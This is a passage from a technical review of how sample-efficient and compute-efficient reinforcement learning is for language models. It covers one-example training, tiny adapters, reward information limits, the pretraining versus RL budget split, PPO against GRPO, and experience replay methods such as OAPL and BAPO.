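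The same question of how to count pretraining arises for language models. Pretraining takes a lot of data and computation, but many RL runs can start from the same pretrained model, so that total can be divided among them.

### One problem and thirteen parameters

RL on a single problem can improve a pretrained model. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on one problem. The best single problem raised the model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same accuracy.

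However, each response to the problem counts as a sample. The model wrote 1,024 responses at every step, and its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps, so the run used over a million samples. The method reduces the number of problems people have to write, but it doesn't improve sample efficiency in the sense of 1/S.

The sail problem also wasn't hard for the model. Before training, it gave the expected answer, 12.8, in 6.3% of attempts, and the more accurate 12.7 in another 58%. Training on almost any one of the problems Wang and colleagues tried raised the MATH500 score by at least 30 points. The exceptions were two problems on which the model rarely earned a reward.

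Part of the gain came from correcting the format of answers, whether training used one problem or the full dataset. Encouraging more varied output, with no reward for correctness, raised the score by 27.4 points. *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026) found that one-example training did worse than ordinary GRPO on most benchmarks. But *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology.

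Results from Qwen models may not generalise to other models. Clay and colleagues trained two models with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved, while a version of OLMo 3 fell from 86% to about 32% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They argue that repeated training on a narrow set of problems strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, which in Qwen's case includes good mathematical reasoning.

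RL can also work while changing very little of the network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, found that even the smallest standard add-on matched training all the weights when it used RL to teach mathematics to Llama-3.1-8B. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrank the add-on to 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. Training these with RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, while training them to imitate written solutions reached only 83%.

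That 15-point gain may be inflated, because another comparison in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2%. The results on six harder benchmarks are more convincing. Training 196 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 53.2%, compared with 55.2% for training all 7.6 billion. Larger models needed smaller add-ons, which suggests that RL was mostly adjusting how they used existing abilities. But the GSM8K runs still used about 90,000 responses, so a small update doesn't imply a small number of samples.

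Thinking Machines Lab explains these results by how little information a reward carries. If a response is simply right or wrong, its reward provides at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds one time in ten, and 0.00002 bits when it succeeds one time in a million. R1-Zero's 5.3 million responses therefore supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. The limit applies to methods that learn only from the reward. A system that also learns to predict its environment, as EfficientZero does, can get much more from each sample.

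### Dividing computation between pretraining and RL

If RL depends so heavily on its starting point, a developer with a fixed budget has to decide how to divide it among the training stages. Pavel Izmailov's research group studied this question in chess, where many small models can be trained through every stage. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied GRPO to chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if every move was correct.

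From 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they fitted a joint scaling law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves on the first attempt, and C is the computation spent on RL. L is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts moves in unseen human games. The function f gives the expected score at a reference amount of RL computation, C₀. The slope g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL computation and depends on the numbers of parameters, N, and pretraining tokens, T.

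Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and models pretrained on more data improved faster during RL. For example, a hypothetical model that scores 40% after a reference amount of RL computation and gains 10 points with each tenfold increase would need ten times that amount to reach 50%. A better-pretrained model that scores 45% and gains 12.5 points per tenfold increase would need only about 2.5 times the reference amount. If both models are the same size and write responses of similar length, the second would also need about a quarter as many samples.

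As the computation budget grew, the best split between pretraining and RL shifted towards RL. For a model with 20 million parameters, RL's best share rose from 5% to 32%. The law fitted across model sizes gave a best share of about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model and 28% for one with 680 million. Starting RL early from a weak model wasted computation. Extra computation was often better used on pretraining than on RL for raising pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. RL barely improved pass@16 in the larger models.

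Shen and colleagues checked the pattern on mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model, starting RL after 14 different amounts of pretraining between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Longer pretraining again gave higher scores and faster improvement. They did not vary the model's size in this test, and the budgets in both experiments were tiny by commercial standards, so the percentages don't show how a leading AI company should divide its budget. The straight-line relationship also stops holding as scores approach their maximum.

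### Whether pretraining uses up the gains or adds to them

Pretraining may already provide the gains that were easiest to make in games. Some of the largest gains there came from extra training tasks that taught networks to interpret the screen, which a language model doesn't need. It also doesn't have to discover basic behaviour by chance, as a random policy in Minecraft does. The results from single problems and tiny add-ons suggest that much of what RL does is make existing abilities more reliable. In *On-Policy Distillation*, Lu (2025) similarly describes pretraining as teaching general capacities and later training as eliciting particular behaviour. If so, the rates of improvement measured in games overstate how much RL methods for language models can still improve.

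But pretraining also keeps improving, which gives language models a source of sample efficiency that Atari systems lacked because they started from random weights. If a new base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in a million, the attempts needed per success fall about a thousandfold with no change to the RL method. That is twice the reduction from DQN to EfficientZero. The chess results support this view. Better pretraining reduced the RL computation needed for a given score, and the best share of the budget to spend on RL rose as pretraining improved.

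The first argument is stronger as a forecast for RL methods applied to a fixed base model. The second matters more for predicting how many samples each new generation of models will need on a fixed task. But a thousandfold jump is unlikely to be typical. In the chess experiments, the slope rose with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, so each further improvement of the same size required multiplying the data by the same factor. Pretraining should also help least with skills that people rarely write down, because it does little to raise the starting success rate on them.

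## 2024–2026: What a sample costs when the model generates it

Pretraining reduces the number of samples a language model needs, but each sample takes far more computation to generate than an Atari frame. A game emulator is a small program, and simulating DQN's whole run would cost only about $5. Researchers who reduced the number of frames usually did so by using more computation for learning. A language model generates its own samples and runs its whole network once for every token, so a 10,000-token answer takes 10,000 passes through a network with billions of weights. Needing fewer samples now saves computation directly, but only the computation used to generate them.

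### Generation's share of the cost

To see how large that part is, Gholipour and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, using GRPO on 16 processors. They timed the first 60 steps, each of which involved generating responses, scoring them, updating the weights and copying the new weights to the machines that generate responses. Generation took 49% of the time when response lengths matched a commercial service's logs, and 58% when they lengthened the responses to imitate long reasoning. The test was small, and they cite other measurements of about 70%, 85% and, for very long responses, over 90%.

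Generation takes this long even though, by the usual rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it. In training, the model can process all the tokens of a finished response at once, but it has to generate them one at a time, and the processors spend much of the generation time fetching weights from memory. If every update waits for the whole batch, machines that finish early also sit idle until the longest response is done.

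### The limit on savings from reuse

Suppose generation accounts for a share f of the total cost, and a developer uses each response k times instead of once. If the number and size of the updates stay the same, the new cost as a fraction of the old one is

1 − f + f/k

The cost cannot fall below 1 − f however large k becomes, so reuse can cut the cost by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f).

| Generation's share of cost | Saving if each response is used twice | Used eight times, as in DQN | Limit |
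|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 58% | 1.4-fold | 2.0-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 70% | 1.5-fold | 2.6-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 85% | 1.7-fold | 3.9-fold | 6.7-fold |
| 90% | 1.8-fold | 4.7-fold | 10-fold |

These figures assume that training on an old response is as useful as training on a new one. In *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues instead model reuse as a source of extra noise, which grows as the policy drifts away from the one that wrote the responses. Because of this noise, training may need more updates. If generation's share is 70%, using each response twice stops saving anything once training needs 54% more updates. In OpenAI Five, using each sample two or three times could double the number of updates needed.

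If generating samples takes 90% of the computation and learning takes as much as before, even a 500-fold reduction in samples, like the one from DQN to EfficientZero, would cut the total less than tenfold. But some of the advances in games also reduced the computation for learning. Rainbow matched DQN with about 28 times fewer updates, and BBF made about 16 times fewer than DQN. The tenfold limit doesn't apply to methods like these, because they reduce the computation for both generation and learning.

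The limit also matters little when something other than generation makes experience slow or expensive to collect. Training a model to repair software may involve waiting for programs to compile and tests to run, and training one to design chemistry experiments involves waiting for laboratory results. If collecting experience makes up 99% of the cost, reuse could in principle reduce the total 100-fold.

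### Cheaper rollouts and more useful ones

Developers can also generate each response faster. In speculative decoding, for example, a fast source such as a small model drafts several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. The strictest versions leave the distribution of responses unchanged, so training still needs as many samples as before.

Faster generation reduces the benefit of needing fewer samples. Suppose generation takes 90% of training time and engineers make it three times as fast. Total training time falls to 40% of its old level, and generation now takes 75% of it. The largest speedup possible from reusing samples therefore drops from tenfold to fourfold.

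Other methods aim to make each response more useful, for example by avoiding groups with identical rewards, which give GRPO no learning signal. Such groups become more common as the model gets better at its training problems. With eight responses per group, about 43% of groups have identical rewards on a problem the model solves 90% of the time, and 66% do on one it solves 95% of the time. GRESO uses each problem's past rewards to predict which groups will have identical rewards and skips them. According to Gholipour and colleagues, it needed up to 3.35 times fewer responses for about the same accuracy, but training was only 2.0 times as fast.

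Of the 80 methods compared, 50 have reported gains only in faster or cheaper execution, 17 only in learning from less generated data, and 12 in both; one has no reported figure. Leaving out one of these measurements matters most for systems that generate and train at the same time. These systems often learn from slightly outdated responses, which could increase the number of updates needed enough to cancel the time saved on each one, yet most of their developers measured only speed.

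Reported speed-ups also depend heavily on the comparison. The HybridFlow system was 1.5 to 20.6 times as fast as its baselines, depending on the configuration. Gholipour and colleagues therefore prefer to compare the processor-hours needed to reach a given quality. DeepScaleR's developers came close to reporting this. They capped responses at 8,000 tokens early in training and raised the cap in stages to 24,000. Training took about 3,800 GPU-hours. They estimated that using the full length throughout would have taken 70,000 GPU-hours, but did not run that version.

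### When a learned critic pays for itself

GRPO dropped PPO's value function, or critic, a classic tool for saving samples. If the critic's estimate falls sharply after one step, PPO can penalise that step instead of the whole attempt. But training the critic takes computation, and its errors can distort the policy's updates.

In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), most of them at Scale AI, compared PPO and GRPO to test when a critic is worth using. They did more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same rule for updating the policy and received a reward only at the end of each attempt. The researchers varied the batch size (the number of attempts per update) and how heavily PPO relied on its critic.

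On maths problems, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points with batches of 4 and 16, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with batches of 1,024 and 4,096. The team also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, in up to 64 turns. On these tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, but the two methods were within 0.6 points of each other with batches of 2,048.

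At small batch sizes, PPO's critic saved computation as well as samples. On the computer tasks, PPO with batches of 128 matched GRPO with batches of 512. Both made 200 updates, so PPO learned from about 25,600 attempts and GRPO from 102,400. PPO used 91 GPU-hours, compared with 342 for GRPO. Generation made up about 80% of GRPO's computation in these runs, so using each response four times would have reduced the total by at most a factor of 2.5. The critic reduced it by almost a factor of four because smaller batches require less computation for learning as well as generation. With batches of 2,048, however, GRPO matched PPO using 18% to 29% less computation.

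PPO had some help in this comparison because its critic had access to the tests that graded each task and had already trained on 250 batches of 64 attempts. Counting those attempts, if they were all new, reduces the saving in samples from fourfold to about 2.5-fold. Each setup on the computer tasks had only one training run.

Wei and colleagues explain the fading advantage by how closely each update points in the best direction for raising the expected reward. They measure this with a cosine, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an unrelated direction:

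expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

B is the batch size, ν measures how noisy the method's updates are, and c is the cosine the method would reach with an unlimited batch. A critic usually reduces ν, but its errors reduce c. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 400, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000.

| Batch size | PPO's cosine | GRPO's cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 2,048 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
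| 6,000 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 32,768 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

A larger batch averages out noise but can't correct the critic's systematic errors. It may also do little to improve the critic's training. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that larger batches shrank the policy's gradients, a sign of less noise, while the critic's gradients shrank only slightly and remained much noisier than the policy's.

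The critic helps more on longer tasks. In Pendulum, a simple control task, GRPO overtook a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic at a batch size of 4 when episodes lasted five actions, 256 when they lasted 25, and 65,536 when they lasted 200. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, versions of PPO that relied less on the critic still outperformed GRPO at 65,536. Critics may therefore become more useful as language models take on longer tasks, especially for developers who can't run large batches. The language models in the study had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, so GRPO could catch up at different batch sizes in the largest models.

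### Information per unit of computation

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that RL gives a model far less to learn from than pretraining does for the same amount of computation. In pretraining, the model predicts each token and then sees the correct one. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, the correct token provides at most about 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits for most of training because the model can already guess much of the text. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit for an entire response.

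| Type of training | Tokens per signal | Information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, at the start | 1 | At most 16 bits |
| Pretraining, most of the time | 1 | About 3 bits |
| RL on long reasoning | More than 10,000 | Less than 0.0001 bits |
| RL on tasks that take a person over an hour | About 1 million | Less than 0.000001 bits |

Ord estimates an overall reduction of 1,000-fold to 1,000,000-fold, but acknowledges weaknesses in the comparison. The figures are upper limits, and a model may not absorb all the information it receives. Partial credit can raise the limit for RL. Some bits are also worth more than others, since knowing whether an answer was right helps more with a task than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Ord suspects that the shortage of information mainly limits breadth, so RL makes models very good at the tasks they practise but improves other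 abilities less than pretraining did.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) replies that RL often produces large gains in as few as ten updates, which would be almost impossible in pretraining. Most of the information in pretraining has no bearing on whether the model will succeed at a particular task, while the reward measures only success. The essay also says, without giving measurements, that training a model to imitate its own successful answers usually works less well than RL, even though it provides a signal for every token.

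Experiments by Morris and colleagues provide some support. On maths problems, imitating written solutions required changing 100 to 1,000 times as many parameters as RL to reach the same performance. They suggest that when a model samples many answers, the features that affect the reward add up and the rest cancel out, whereas a single written solution doesn't show which features matter. But RL used the model's own answers and imitation used solutions written by others, so the difference may not come from the reward alone.

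The essay accepts that RL still provides very little information, and so works only when the model can already almost do the task. This also helps explain why Atari systems that started from random weights needed so much play.

RL's efficiency can improve quickly even if its information rate is low. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much computation per bit as pretraining, reaching any given score would take more computation, but the amount needed could still halve just as often. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord's separate estimate of how RL scales, suggests that RL's compute efficiency has probably improved substantially since OpenAI's early reasoning models.

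Progress would slow if the information rate kept falling, which could happen as developers train models on longer tasks. Ord cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found that the length of the tasks models can complete was doubling every seven months. If the number of tokens per attempt grew in proportion, the information per token would halve every seven months. Training methods would then have to double the value of each bit every seven months to keep models learning at the same rate per token. Dorner's average doubling time for sample efficiency on Atari was 13 months, but the length of those games did not change.

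## 2023–2026: Reusing old rollouts when training language models

DQN trained on each transition about eight times and SAC about 256 times. Most language-model developers have instead used each response for a single update and discarded it, even though generating responses takes at least half the computation. Several research groups have recently reintroduced the replay buffer, but so far it has saved much less than it did in games.

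### Why developers discarded old responses

The mathematics behind PPO and GRPO assumes that the current policy generated each response, an assumption that off-policy methods such as DQN and SAC don't need. Reinforcement learning in games and robotics usually reuses data through methods with an off-policy critic, but the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes these methods as unexplored for language models.

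Fresh data also seemed easy to get, because generating it requires only more passes through the model, without a robot or outside simulator. That argument was stronger for short replies than for 10,000-token reasoning.

In practice, the data is rarely on-policy, because the machines that generate responses often run on slightly old weights. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) point out in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* that some programming tasks last hours or days, and different parts of one response can come from different versions of the model.

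Rounding is one reason the generation and training software can produce different results from identical weights. For example, one four-bit number format can represent 2 and 3 but nothing in between. Adding 0.5 and 0.5 and then 2 gives 3. Adding 0.5 to 2 first gives 2.5, which rounds to 2, and adding the other 0.5 gives 2 again. Generation software handles one token at a time and training software handles many at once, so they may add the same numbers in different orders. Developers can force both to use the same order, but this makes the processors less efficient.

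### Importance ratios and their limits

The standard correction is the importance ratio. For token t of a response to question x, with μ as the generating policy and π as the current one, it is

ρₜ = π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / μ(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

An exact correction multiplies the update for the whole response by the product of all its ratios. This product becomes extremely noisy in long responses. If the logarithms of the ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the variance of the product over T tokens is

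e^(Tσ²) − 1

If σ is 0.02, a typical ratio is within about 2% of 1, and the variance is 0.49 for a 1,000-token response and 54 for a 10,000-token one. At the longer length, a few responses would dominate each update.

Most systems therefore weight each token only by its own ratio. This avoids multiplying the ratios together, but it ignores how likely the current policy was to reach that point in the response. A single ratio can still be very large for a rare token, so many systems cap it, as V-trace does, and often set the cap at 2. Others ignore tokens whose ratios fall outside a set range. Both methods slightly bias the average update.

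Marek and Ryabinin explain why even small errors of this kind can ruin a training run. Suppose every response earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The average update is zero if the generating and training policies match, but if they differ, it pulls the trained model towards the generating one. The developer then copies the new weights to the generating machines, where the same rounding error shifts the probabilities again, and the next update pulls the model further in the same direction. GRPO's group average doesn't prevent this drift, because the expected advantage is rarely zero partway through a response, being positive after a promising start and negative after a mistake.

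In symbols, let s be the gradient of a token's log-probability, which is the direction that makes the token more likely, and let s̄ be its average over the tokens that μ might generate. The expected update is

E[R] · s̄ + Cov(R, s)

where R is the reward or advantage. Only the covariance depends on which tokens led to which rewards. Marek and Ryabinin's method, score centering, subtracts s̄ from each token's gradient to remove the drift.

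The team tested score centering on a 30-billion-parameter model by rounding the numbers in the generating copy more and more coarsely. With mild rounding, training was stable without any correction. With coarser rounding, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% accuracy on the training problems and capped ratios reached 51%. At the coarsest setting, score centering reached 30%, capped ratios 12%, and every other method less than 5%. When the team tested old data by updating a small model's generating copy only once every 64 steps, combining score centering with importance ratios worked better than score centering alone.

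### OAPL

Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, do without importance weights. Their method, OAPL, starts from a goal that includes the generating policy:

maximise E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ μ)

The expectation is over responses y from π, and r(y) is the reward. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from μ, and β sets the penalty for moving. For a given question, define

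V = β ln E_μ[e^(r(y)/β)]

π*(y) = μ(y) · e^((r(y) − V)/β)

V is the constant that makes the probabilities in π* add up to 1. With these definitions, the goal above equals V − β KL(π ‖ π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match, so the best policy is π* itself. Taking the logarithm of its definition gives

β ln(π*(y) / μ(y)) = r(y) − V

OAPL trains π to satisfy this equation by reducing the squared error

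(β ln(π(y) / μ(y)) − (r(y) − V̂))²

where V̂ estimates V from a group of responses to the same question.

If two of eight responses are correct and β is 1, V̂ is about 0.36. The loss is then lowest when π makes each correct response 1.9 times as likely as under μ and each wrong one 0.7 times as likely, which raises the model's chance of success from 25% to 48%. With β at 0.5, the chance of success would rise to 71%. If all eight responses are wrong, the loss is lowest when π stays at μ, so OAPL learns no more from such a group than GRPO does.

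The equation applies to every response, whichever policy generated it, so old responses need no reweighting. The ratio π/μ still appears, but inside a logarithm, which turns the product of token ratios into a sum. In the 10,000-token example above, the sum has a variance of 4, compared with 54 for the product. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) also replaces the usual objective with one suited to stored data.

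On maths problems, Ritter and colleagues updated the generating copy of a 4-billion-parameter model only once every 50 steps. On all three competitions they tested, OAPL still beat a version of GRPO whose data was at most one step old. Training also stayed stable when they updated the copy every 100 steps.

For programming, Ritter and colleagues tried to match DeepCoder, a public 14-billion-parameter model trained with a version of GRPO. They started from the same base model, generated eight responses per problem, and trained on them for about 400 updates without refreshing the copy of the model that generated them. They then generated new responses to 4,000 of the problems and trained on those four times. The resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder on 279 test problems after about 200,000 responses, compared with DeepCoder's 650,000. Counting each of DeepCoder's shorter early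 responses as half a response reduces its total to about 580,000, which is still 2.9 times as many.

This threefold saving may not all come from the OAPL loss. DeepCoder's developers weren't trying to minimise samples, and Ritter and colleagues removed problems that the base model never solved. They also reported the best of four checkpoints and couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published score. The saving also doesn't come mainly from replay, since the first round used each response only once. The experiment is better evidence that a language model can learn from very old responses than that training on them repeatedly helps.

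### How much to replay

*Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* (Arnal and colleagues, 2026) directly tests training on the same responses more than once. In its system, some processors add responses to a replay buffer while others train on random batches from it.

Reuse makes each update cheaper, but the responses are older and the batches are less varied. *RL Experience Replay* (2026), a technical summary of the paper, gives a formula for the best compromise. Let c be the cost of generating a response divided by the cost of training on it, and let h be the number of steps a response stays in the buffer. The best average number of uses per response is

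√(c / (k + 1/h))

where k measures how strongly the responses in the buffer are correlated with one another. Suppose k is 0.1 and h is 10. If generating a response costs the same as training on it, each response should serve about 2.2 times. If generation costs five times as much, the best number is 5. Only when generation is cheap does using each response once come close to the optimum. The formula assumes that h is already fixed. In the full theory, the best h depends on how quickly old responses make the updates noisier.

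In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a well-chosen replay buffer reached the same accuracy with up to about 40% less computation. One good configuration used five processors for generation and three for training, instead of six and two. If the original split kept every processor busy, generation took 75% of the computation, and the new split uses each response about 1.8 times as often. Computation per update then falls by a third, which matches the earlier formula for the savings from reuse. Replay made each update slightly less effective, but the savings in computation more than made up for this. Larger buffers slowed learning but made it more stable, and sometimes raised the best accuracy.

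*ReFlow* (2026) cautions that replay alone doesn't guarantee faster training, because it also changes how work should be divided among the machines.

A language model can learn from data far older than a typical buffer would hold. One experiment in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) generated eight responses to each training problem and then trained only on that fixed set. Training with small batches, for 1,259 updates, gave an average score of 44.2% on five maths tests, compared with 41.9% for large batches and 157 updates. The extra updates helped more than the staleness hurt, though batch size could also affect learning in other ways.

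OpenAI Five, by contrast, learned significantly more slowly when its data was about eight versions old. However, the number of updates only roughly indicates how much a policy has changed, and language-model developers typically use very small learning rates.

### Choosing what to replay

Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) adapted prioritised replay to language models in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*. Their method replays responses with large advantages, positive or negative, more often, just as the Atari version does for transitions with large temporal-difference errors. A lone correct answer in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65, so the system draws it about 1.6 times as often as a correct answer from a group where half the answers are correct. Unlike a temporal-difference error, the stored advantage is not updated, because that would require generating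 the whole group again.

Each batch keeps all its new responses and adds half as many old ones from the previous ten steps. This raised average scores on five maths tests by about 0.6 points for models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and by 1.66 points for a 4-billion-parameter model. Simpler replay methods, which mixed old and new responses in one pool, brought no consistent gain and lowered the largest model's score by 0.8 to 1.8 points.

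Raising the age limit from 10 steps to 60 lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 16.6% to 15.3%. OAPL succeeded after 400 updates, but its loss keeps the policy close to the one that generated the data. Yoo and colleagues use GRPO's ordinary clipped objective, which doesn't pull the policy back toward that earlier one.

*ExGRPO* (Zhan and colleagues, 2026) also mixes old and new responses. According to Yoo and colleagues, it chooses old questions by how often the model answered them correctly and by the entropy of the model's responses. Across five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, it beat on-policy training by an average of 3.5 points on maths tests and 7.6 points on general ones. It also kept training stable in some cases where on-policy training failed.

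*Buffer Matters* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BAPO, which keeps a buffer of problems the model recently failed. Every few steps, the current model tries them again, and BAPO trains on the new answers if the success rate has risen above a threshold but is below 100%. It fills any remaining space in the batch with good responses from the last three steps.

BAPO is the closest counterpart to MuZero's Reanalyse, since both return to old problems with a better policy. But Reanalyse needed no new game frames because it searched inside a learned model, while BAPO has to generate new samples. BAPO mainly improves the choice of problems. That choice made a large difference on a number puzzle, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 60.3% with BAPO, 51.6% without the reused good responses, and 47.8% without the second attempts at hard problems. Ordinary GRPO scored 49.4%.

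### Comparisons at equal computation

Some of these gains come from extra computation. Yoo and colleagues' method trains on more tokens per step than GRPO, so they also compared the two after equal amounts of learning computation. The BAPO paper counted responses and compared BAPO with GRPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that generates more responses to replace groups in which every response received the same reward.

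| Method | Compared with | Responses generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay buffer, 7B model | The same system without a buffer | Fewer | Same accuracy for up to 40% less computation |
| Prioritised replay, 4B model | GRPO with equal learning computation | 14% fewer | 0.75 points higher |
| BAPO, 1.5B model | GRPO | 8% more | 4.4 points higher |
| BAPO, 1.5B model | DAPO | 62% fewer | 1.8 points higher |
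| OAPL, 14B model | DeepCoder | 69% fewer | Equal or slightly higher |

The replay buffer clearly keeps its advantage when computation is counted, because the comparison is already in terms of computation. BAPO probably keeps its advantage too, since Wan and colleagues report that it trains about as fast as GRPO. On a 7-billion-parameter model, however, BAPO only tied with DAPO on the number puzzle (68.1% each).

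The evidence for prioritised replay is weaker. It finished training 2.05 points ahead of GRPO but had used 29% more learning computation. The 0.75-point lead that remains after accounting for this is small compared with the variation between training runs, and a single run with an 8-billion-parameter model showed no gain. OAPL probably saved computation as well as samples, but the comparison is between two separately developed systems.

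Claims of much larger reductions depend on the baseline. Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Squeeze the Soaked Sponge* that their replay method, ReMix, used 30 to 450 times fewer responses than a group of 15 recent models. This compares ReMix with other developers' final models, so it doesn't show that ReMix needs 30 times fewer samples to reach a fixed score. Wan and colleagues list ReMix's published average on five maths tests as 50.5%, while their own GRPO run from the same starting model averaged 51.6% using 677,000 responses.

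### Rebuilding a training run from its archive

Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved every response from complete RL runs and tested how much of the learning they could reproduce from the archive. In the main experiment, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 responses to each of 256 questions per step, or about 4.1 million responses in total. The run used MaxRL, which is related to GRPO but gives more weight to questions the model rarely solves.

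They first took a fresh copy of the base model and repeated the original updates in order, with the same responses and rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose at first and then fell almost to zero by step 100, although the replay should in principle have reproduced the original run exactly. With capped importance ratios, the copy kept up with the original run until about step 600, then deteriorated sharply and only partly recovered.

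Small numerical differences are enough to start the collapse. Let π be the policy that wrote the archived responses, π⁺ the same policy restricted to its correct answers, and π̂ the copy. For each question, the average repeated update pushes the copy to increase

−KL(π⁺ ‖ π̂) + KL(π ‖ π̂)

The first term pulls the copy towards the correct answers. The second, which comes from subtracting the average reward, pushes the copy away from the policy that generated the data. In the original run the two policies were the same, so the second term had no effect. Once the copy differs slightly, the second term increases the difference with each update.

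Sheng and colleagues then ignored the rewards and trained the copy to imitate every archived response, right or wrong, with one update per batch in the original order. This likelihood replay pulls the copy towards the policy that generated each batch, so it corrects small differences instead of amplifying them. The copy followed the original learning curve closely, with an average gap over the whole run of between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points on four benchmarks. The method also recovered the final performance of GRPO runs.

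Imitating wrong answers can improve a model because each batch reflects the skill of the policy that wrote it. If the original model solves 30% of problems at one step and 31% soon afterwards, its later responses contain that improvement even without labels. The order of the batches therefore matters. When the team replayed the archive backwards, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 57% to 70% within 100 updates, then fell back to 57% as the copy trained on responses from earlier, weaker policies.

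The team next tried to match the original run's final performance by training the base model repeatedly on only the last batch. The table shows the average gap from that run's final pass@k scores, in percentage points.

| Model and test | Before training | Last batch only | Whole archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | 7.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, logic puzzles | 71.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
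| SmolLM2-360M, GSM8K | 22.6 | 5.2 | 0.3 |

For the Qwen model, one batch of 4,096 responses, or 0.1% of the archive, was enough to recover almost all of the original run's performance. On MATH-500, half of that batch was enough. The smaller SmolLM2 needed the last 50 batches to come within one point of the original run. In a maze task, the last batch gave a success rate of 15.7% and the last ten batches gave 24.7%, compared with 25.2% for the original run.

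Old rollouts can also be used to combine skills in one model or transfer them to a smaller one. A model trained on the last batches from a maths run and a logic-puzzle run scored 46.4% on maths, the same as the maths specialist, and 68.3% on the puzzles, compared with the puzzle specialist's 69.7%. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on the larger model's last batch did about as well on two maths tests as one trained on fresh responses from the finished larger model.

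### The cost of finding better behaviour

These results suggest that RL uses most of its samples to find better behaviour and needs few to learn it once found. The original run needed 1,000 rounds of generation to reach a policy that the base model could learn to imitate from one batch in 200 updates. But producing that batch required the original run or an equivalent one, so likelihood replay doesn't reduce the samples needed for the first success. It saves samples when a developer restarts training, changes the base model or merges several specialists. *RLEP* (2025) had already restarted training from scratch with a mixture of new responses and old ones from a finished run.

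This is also part of the reason replay has helped less with language models than with games. An Atari network that starts from random weights can keep learning from the same transition over hundreds of updates, while a pretrained language model learns quickly from a good response, so repeating it adds less.

The archive experiments don't show which part of the search for better behaviour takes the most resources. In the original run, the model had to generate rare successes and learn from right-or-wrong rewards which features of a response to reinforce. The last batch already contains the results of both. Better exploration would reduce the resources needed for the first part, while a more informative training signal could reduce those needed for the second, even if the model generated the same responses.

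## 2024–2026: Planning and learned world models when training language models

Game-playing systems used search to find better moves, then used those moves as training targets. The search relied on either the game's real rules, as in AlphaGo Zero, or a learned model of the game, as in MuZero. Whether language models can use these techniques depends on what happens after the language model acts.

When a language model solves a maths problem, the next state is exactly the text so far plus the new token, so a world model would have nothing to learn. An agent that browses the web, edits software or calls other tools also receives replies, such as a new page or an error message. Its developers must either run the real environment to get each reply or train a world model to predict it.

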